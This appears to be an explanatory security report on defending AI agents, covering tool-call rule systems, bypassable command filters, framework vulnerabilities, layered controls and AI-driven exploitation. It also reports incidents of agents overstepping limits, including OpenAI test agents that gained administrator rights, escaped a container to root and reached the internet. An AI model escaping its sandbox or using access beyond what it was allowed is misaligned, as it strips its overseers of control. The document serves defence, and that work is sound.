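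| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with Progent | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0% |

The first two columns of results come from runs without attacks. Progent stopped the attacks, but with GPT-4o it also blocked nearly nine-tenths of the work the agent could otherwise do. Li and colleagues found that the lists became less accurate with more tools, and the errors built up until Progent blocked almost every useful tool.

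Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. A company whose staff can approve extra permissions might lose less work, but its staff would have to answer more requests. The models in the table are older. The researchers chose them because newer models have probably been trained on the standard attacks, but a newer model might draft better lists.

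Li and colleagues did not test SEAgent. It would probably perform poorly too, because every AgentDyn task requires the agent to follow some instruction from outside text, and SEAgent's first rule blocks many actions after the agent has read such text.

Neither system checks what the agent tells the user. If the supplier's email led the agent to write in its summary that the supplier had changed its bank account, Maya might send money to a thief, even though the agent had made no forbidden call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this among Progent's limitations and warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules.

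### Filters that match text

Many coding agents use a simpler safeguard, which checks the text of each command against a list of forbidden patterns before passing it to the command shell. The security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 popular open-source agents as of May 2026 and found this protection inadequate in 10 of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Adversa considers the approach structurally unsound. As with OpenClaw's flawed command check, the shell can rewrite a command after the filter has approved it.

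To take over one of the 10 surveyed agents, an attacker must first get the model to produce the harmful command, and the agent must run commands without approval or without an effective sandbox. But developers often choose such settings for automated work.

The exception was an agent called Continue, which splits a command into its parts and converts them to a standard form before checking it. None of Adversa's 21 attempts to get around this check ran without permission, though Adversa says some gaps remain. Until other agents adopt a similar check, Adversa recommends running them where they can't reach the developer's keys and passwords, so that these stay protected even if the agents' filters fail.

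SEAgent and Progent avoid much of this problem when each tool does one clearly defined thing. For example, a rule can compare the recipient of an email with a list. But a command shell takes an entire command as its argument, and a Progent rule that matches patterns in that command has the same weakness as the filters. SEAgent can treat the shell as a single highly sensitive tool and block its use after the agent has read untrusted text, which is safer but would stop a coding agent from doing much of its work.

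Developers also train models to give the user's instructions more weight than text from a tool, which provides some protection. However, *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) found that agent software can give untrusted text a higher instruction level than its source warrants. If the model follows that text, rules enforced outside the model can still stop the resulting tool call.

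### Flaws outside the tool calls

As *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out, a control can check only the actions that pass through it. SEAgent and Progent check what an agent tries to do, so they don't detect flaws in the framework's server code. An attacker could exploit the Chainlit and LangGraph flaws through requests to the server, without the agent making a tool call.

Developers have to look for such flaws in the code itself. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents a tool that helps by examining an agent's source code and recording which checks and permissions surround each sensitive operation. It enforces no rules while the agent runs, so it complements systems such as Progent.

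Toyoda and colleagues note that most access-control systems for agents make their decisions inside the agent's own process. An attacker who exploits a server flaw to run code in that process could probably change the rules or skip the check, even though the agent itself cannot.

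## What the cases share and which layers would have limited the damage

Rules on tool calls would have made little difference in most of these cases, because the attacker either sent requests straight to a server or used rights the agent's software already had. How far the attacker could go depended on other restrictions, such as a cloud role's permissions or the connections a firewall allowed.

The weaknesses, boundaries and rights gained in the table below come from published accounts. The last column names whoever recommended the control, built it or explained its effect. "Inference" marks a control based on how the attack works rather than on a published account.

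| Case | First weakness | Boundary crossed | Rights gained | Attack or research | Control that would have stopped or limited it | Basis for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlit | File-reading flaw | From a user's session to the server's files | The server's keys and passwords | Research | Narrow permissions for the application's cloud role | Feick |
| LangGraph | SQL injection | From a search filter to the code that loads saved work | Those of the server process | Research | The SQLite update, which keeps false records from the loader | Porat |
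| Langflow, May 2026 | Code execution without a login | From the internet to the server, then to a cloud account | Those of a working AWS key | Attack | A key with access to only a few services | Inference |
| Langflow, June 2026 | A list that revealed other users' flows | Between users | Use of another user's flow and its keys | Attack, no reported theft | An ownership check on every route | Langflow's developers |
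| OpenClaw | Input that gets code running in the sandbox | From the sandbox to the host, and from caller to owner | The owner's | Research | Separate tokens for owners and non-owners, and checks on opened files | OpenClaw's developers |
| AutoGen Studio | Faulty check on where requests came from | From a web page to a developer's computer | Those of the developer's account | Research | A separate account or virtual machine for the browsing agent | Microsoft |
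| AgentCore | None, only permission to run code | From the caller's permissions to the role's | Everything the role can reach | Research | A role no broader than its callers' permissions | AWS |
| AgentCore development kit | Unchecked package name | From an application's input to the interpreter | Code execution and any role's credentials | Research | An interpreter with no role | Inference |
| Dialogflow CX | Shared environment for chatbots' code | Between chatbots in one project | Other chatbots' conversations and replies | Research | A separate environment for each chatbot | Inference |
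| Entra ID | An agent role with too wide a reach | From agents' identities to other programs' | Those of the other programs | Research | A check that the role applies only to agents | Inference |
| OpenAI's package server | Shared credential that could write | From test containers to the server, then the internet | Administrator rights, and later access to Hugging Face | Neither: test agents did it | A firewall that the server's administrator cannot change | OpenAI |

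### When the last step needs no flaw

In LangGraph, OpenClaw and AutoGen Studio, every boundary the attacker could cross was open because of a programming mistake. The developers could therefore break the attack chain themselves, sometimes by fixing a single bug, as they did with the SQLite update.

In the May attack on Langflow, a flaw exposed a key, and every later step relied on permissions that worked as designed. AWS accepted the key because it was genuine. Langflow's developers could close the route to the server, but only the owner of the AWS account could cancel the key or narrow its permissions. The Chainlit flaws could give an attacker access to a cloud account in the same way, while Omar, the contractor in the AgentCore example, did not need to exploit a flaw.

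OpenAI's incident involved both permissions and software flaws. The shared credential had permission to write to the package server, and flaws in Artifactory gave the agents administrator rights.

A company can sort its risks by asking what an attacker could still do if none of the software involved had bugs. The LangGraph chain would disappear, but the AgentCore risk would remain because it comes from overly broad permissions. Such a permission usually has no CVE, severity score or update that fixes it, so a security team that only works from a list of known vulnerabilities will miss it.

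The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a hypothetical example of this pattern. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because the attacker acted under the agent's own identity.

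### What the national agencies recommend

On May 1, 2026, six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, released guidance on securing AI agents. They say that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and that companies should manage their security within existing frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. They recommend multiple overlapping layers of control, or layered access control, so that no single failure compromises the whole system.

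The agencies also refer companies to the "zero trust" architecture published by NIST, the US standards institute, in which a program is not trusted just because it is inside the company's network. They suggest using the lists of threats to generative AI maintained by OWASP, a software security non-profit, to plan defenses before installing an agent. A zero-trust design would have suited AutoGen Studio and OpenClaw, which both trusted local callers too readily.

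The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In its announcement, CISA (2026) similarly told organizations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Many companies will find this hard to accept, since an agent that issues refunds or manages cloud accounts is useful because of that access. The agencies acknowledge the trade-off and recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", according to guidance quoted by TinyFish, a technology company.

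The guidance lists many measures but gives little help in choosing among them. A company with limited staff needs to know which step of an attack each measure blocks.

### Login and ownership checks

A login check stops strangers from sending the first request, and would have kept them away from the Langflow routes that ran visitors' code. An ownership check stops logged-in users from using other people's objects. Neither does much against attackers who misuse access they already have, as in the Chainlit and AgentCore cases.

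The timing of permission checks also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. Suppose the shop ends Omar's contract at noon, but the agent's software checked his permissions at nine and saved the answer. He can keep using his old permissions until the software checks again. The agencies therefore recommend checking permissions for each action.

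They also want every agent to have its own identity and keys, and they want systems to deny access to any agent that isn't in a register of known agents.

These checks take little computing time, but developers have to record an owner for every object and remember to apply the check on every route. They also need rules for shared work, or colleagues who should have access will be refused. A feature for the general public, such as Langflow's public flows, cannot require a login, so its developers have to limit what visitors can send.

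### Isolation

Isolation is meant to stop an attacker who controls one process from reaching the host or other users. It would have helped in Dialogflow CX, where chatbots shared an environment. But an attacker inside an isolated machine can still use whatever the company puts there, including a role's credentials.

An isolated agent also needs a way to exchange files and requests with the rest of the system. Each new connection makes the agent more useful but gives an attacker another place to look for flaws. OpenClaw's file flaws were in the code that handled this exchange.

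Separate virtual machines generally use more memory and start more slowly than containers, which matters to a company that runs thousands of short tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating high-risk agents from others, so a company need not give every agent its own virtual machine. They also recommend keeping agents from writing to the logs. The Langflow attacker who switched off the audit log on a VulnCheck decoy shows why logs need protection, because isolation is easier to repair when investigators can tell what got past it.

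### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Narrow credentials limit what an attacker can do after taking over a server. They were the most widely useful control in these cases because they work against flaws nobody has found yet and misuse that involves no flaw. They don't protect whatever the agent needs for its normal work, such as the orders the shop's refund agent must read.

Short credential lifetimes limit how long an attacker can use a stolen credential. In the May attack on Langflow, the operator began testing the stolen AWS key within minutes and was still trying it more than four hours later. A credential that expired after an hour would not have prevented the first tests, but the later ones would have failed unless the operator had collected a new credential. The operator returned to the server that afternoon and might have done so.

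In a company blog post about OpenAI's incident, Falcon Internet (2026) argues that narrower credentials would not have stopped the chain of flaws but would have greatly reduced the damage. The first claim is convincing because Artifactory had flaws that could be exploited without write permission. The second is less certain because an agent with administrator rights on the package server no longer depended on its original credential.

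The main drawback is upkeep. Someone must work out which permissions each task needs, and a missing one may go unnoticed until a rare task fails. Short-lived credentials also require a service to issue them. If that service stops, the agents stop too, and an attacker who takes it over can use it to obtain credentials.

### Outbound network limits

Outbound limits can stop a compromised server from downloading an attacker's programs, sending out stolen data or contacting internal systems. They don't prevent the use of a key that has already leaked, and they don't stop Omar from getting the order files, because he receives them as a program's output.

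Any permitted destination may become a way out, as name lookups in AgentCore's Sandbox mode and OpenAI's package server did. Administrators therefore need to consider what each permitted system can itself reach.

These limits suit a Langflow server that needs only a model provider and two databases, but they suit a research agent much less well because it may need to read any website. Sometimes a company can change the task instead. The shop's photo tool needs wide internet access because it fetches pictures from whatever address a customer supplies. If customers uploaded their photos to the shop, the tool would need no internet access.

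### Patching

For a known flaw, a patch closes the attackers' route more completely than any other layer, but it can't revoke stolen keys or narrow permissions. A patch may also be incomplete, as the first fixes for Langflow's public flows and Amazon's development kit were.

Companies have to update more than the agent framework. In early September, eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in LiteLLM (which passes requests to many model providers), Kestra (which runs automated workflows) and Starlette (a Python library for web servers). A company may use Starlette without knowing it, because other software depends on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of third-party components, which would at least show the company that it uses Starlette.

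Updates also take work to test and can interrupt service. Chainlit users had to change a database table, and some LangGraph users have to list their own data types before switching on the stricter loader. Delaying an update can be reasonable for an isolated demonstration, but not for an internet-facing server that holds cloud keys.

### Detection

Detection usually starts after an attacker has acted, so its value depends on how quickly someone responds. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert a day after the agents gained administrator rights, and staff let the test continue. Monitoring can also miss confused deputy attacks, which look like normal use.

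The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agent logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured. The logs also cost money to store, and any customer conversations they contain need protection.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts for unauthorized behaviour and a way to halt an agent. The joint guidance goes further and recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is faster than waiting for a person to act, but a false alarm could stop the shop's refunds. The shop could instead suspend only large refunds and let an employee decide about the rest.

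### When layers fail together

Suppose the shop uses three layers to keep code that its agent writes away from customers' orders: a container, file permissions, and a firewall on the same server. In a serious attack, each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

But the same Linux kernel enforces all three. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it controls access to files, memory and the network. An attacker who takes control of it can switch off every restriction it enforces. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of such a shared fault. All three layers then fail either because of the shared fault or, in the other 19 cases out of 20, because each fails separately:

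1/20 + (19/20 × 1/1,000) = 0.05 + 0.00095 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

The shop's risk is 51 times what it would be if the layers were independent. In general, with *n* layers that each fail with probability *p*, and a shared fault with probability *s*, the chance of total failure is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*ⁿ.

However many layers the shop adds, this can't fall below *s* as long as the shared fault defeats all of them. The shop has better options:

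| Change | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Add a fourth layer that the shared fault also defeats | 5.01% |
| Halve the chance of the shared fault | 2.6% |
| Add a fourth layer that the shared fault cannot affect | 0.51% |

The last row assumes that the new layer also fails 1 time in 10. That layer could be a database on another machine that lets the agent's account read only the order in question. Adding it reduces the risk tenfold, while adding a fourth restriction on the same server would barely change the risk.

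The figures are invented, and a company will rarely know its real ones. It can still look for shared faults by listing, for each program, machine and administrator account, the controls that would stop working if an attacker took it over. The package server was one such fault at OpenAI. The server process is another in many agent frameworks, since login checks, ownership checks and rules on tool calls may all run inside it.

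The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central service that decides whether each action is allowed. This makes rules consistent and easier to review, but if every layer relies on the service's decisions, it becomes a shared point of failure, and an attacker who controls it can get past them all. The service therefore needs at least one restriction around it that it doesn't control.

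### Severity scores and the order of repairs

Analysts who assign CVSS scores judge how difficult an attack is, what access it requires and what damage it does. They normally score each flaw separately, so the scores for LangGraph's two flaws, 7.3 and 6.8, did not account for the fact that an attacker could use the first to get the access needed for the second.

Suppose the shop can repair one flaw each night. It has the two LangGraph flaws and another, scored 8.1, on the server that displays its public catalogue. If it repairs the highest score first, it spends the first night on the catalogue server, which holds nothing valuable, and leaves the LangGraph chain open until the second night. Repairing the SQL injection first would close the chain a day earlier. In a company with hundreds of flaws waiting, the delay could be months.

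Severity scores can also mislead when an installation gives everyone the access that a flaw requires. A Linux flaw called Copy Fail lets an ordinary user become root. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Copy Fail* said that Red Hat initially rated it "Moderate" and deferred the fix. Another commenter suggested that this was because an attacker needs local access. That requirement is a real obstacle on a server with two trusted administrators, but a sandbox for AI-written code gives local access to anyone whose code it runs.

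Bugcrowd, a company that organizes searches for security flaws, recommended different responses to the same flaw, Copy Fail, depending on the installation. It recommended the most urgent response where several tenants' code shares a kernel, including in sandboxes for AI-written code, and a standard update where each tenant has a separate virtual machine.

Evidence of attacks can also change which flaws get fixed first. Falcon Internet points out that the Linux flaw OpenAI's agents used in July has a severity score of 7.8, below the critical range, but CISA set a deadline of only three days to fix it.

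The scores are still worth keeping. They give thousands of companies a common starting point, often on the day a flaw becomes public, when nobody may know how it combines with others. Security teams also can't examine every combination. A company with 100 open flaws has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and most of them give an attacker nothing extra. Several of the Langflow flaws also had high scores before attackers used them heavily.

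Security teams would do better to start with the score and then check the assumptions behind it. If a score is low because an attacker would need a login, a stored file or local access, the team should check whether another unfixed flaw or the service itself provides what the attacker needs. It should also consider what the affected server can reach and whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog. CVSS lets companies adjust a score for their own installation, but someone has to make that adjustment for each flaw.

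AI is making it easier to find flaws that can be combined. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview combined four flaws into a working attack that escaped a web browser's sandboxes. Defenders can use such models to look for these combinations in their own systems. However, a flaw's low score is now weaker evidence that attackers will ignore it.

### 948 flaws in a shared kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 4, 2026, describes a system of agents that found 948 exploitable privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel in one run. Each could give someone with limited access to a machine full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, and the agents also wrote a patch for each flaw.

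According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the agents began with 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. They built 1,169 working attacks, which exploited 948 distinct privilege-escalation flaws after OpenAI removed duplicates. The machines ran a standard version of Linux with its security protections enabled.

OpenAI's July run, with an older model, had found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. By October the cost had fallen to about $1,280 each. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) also gives this figure. The October run found more than five times as many flaws, although developers had spent three more months repairing the kernel. The July total therefore reflected the model's limits more than the number of flaws left to find, and the same may be true of October's.

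This matters for agents because containers on a machine usually share its kernel. Companies often run code that a model has just written in containers, which gives an attacker the limited access these flaws require. SecurityWeek reports that on July 19, agents at OpenAI used a known kernel flaw to escape a container and become root on the machine beneath it. From there, they could move through the connected environment.

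Some of the 948 flaws would not let an attacker escape from many containers, because those containers block parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and even if only one in fifty did, there would still be about 19.

Isolation that relies on a shared kernel is therefore reasonable for keeping a company's own trusted programs from interfering with each other, but poor for separating strangers' code or AI-written code from anything valuable. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who becomes root inside it must also find a flaw in the virtualization software to reach the host. The attacker can still reach the machine's cloud credentials, as in AgentCore, so the machine's cloud role should also have narrow permissions.

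Patching alone can't keep up with this many flaws. Radar Digital reports that at the end of the ten-day run and analysis, 61 flaws had fixes in the kernel, 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. At least 545 others were in none of these groups. Each fix must then reach the various Linux versions, and companies usually have to restart their servers to apply it. OpenAI's patches should shorten the work, but people still have to review them.

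### An unknown flaw in 11 minutes

The attackers in a campaign that Amazon reported on November 20 used a zero-day, a flaw for which no patch existed. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes how someone told AI agents to take control of several East Asian universities' servers. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for testing security. Amazon could read the agents' whole history because the attacker had left the Cairn server open to the internet without a login.

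One university server ran MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. In about 11 minutes, the agents examined the application, found a flaw that let them write files outside the intended folder, and used it. They later gained root access to the server. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the attacker used the same flaw against a second university. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026) notes that Amazon inferred this second break-in.

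Well-chosen passwords were still an effective defense on other targets, where the agents failed. They spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without getting in. On another server, they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over six hours, and none worked.

The campaign began on September 8. Ferris (2026), in *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own*, dates the patch to November 18, about ten weeks later, while Bureau of AI says the fix was still waiting for the next release. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on November 23 and gave US federal agencies until November 26 to fix it. Installing every update immediately would not have protected a university from this flaw in September, because no patch had been released.

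Companies need to patch quickly because attackers keep using old flaws. The first Langflow flaw known to have been exploited was still letting attackers into servers more than a year after the fix. Companies also have to plan for the weeks when a flaw has no patch or only the attacker knows about it. Keeping an application off the public internet, running it under an account with few rights and limiting its network connections can help even before anyone has identified the flaw.

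Amazon security chief CJ Moses warns in the company's report, which Greig quotes, that an agent can finish such an attack faster than many security teams can assess an alert by hand. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for deciding whether a serious alert is false would be too slow to prevent the first 11 minutes of this attack. It could still limit what followed if the server's permissions and network connections kept the attacker from getting much further in the meantime.
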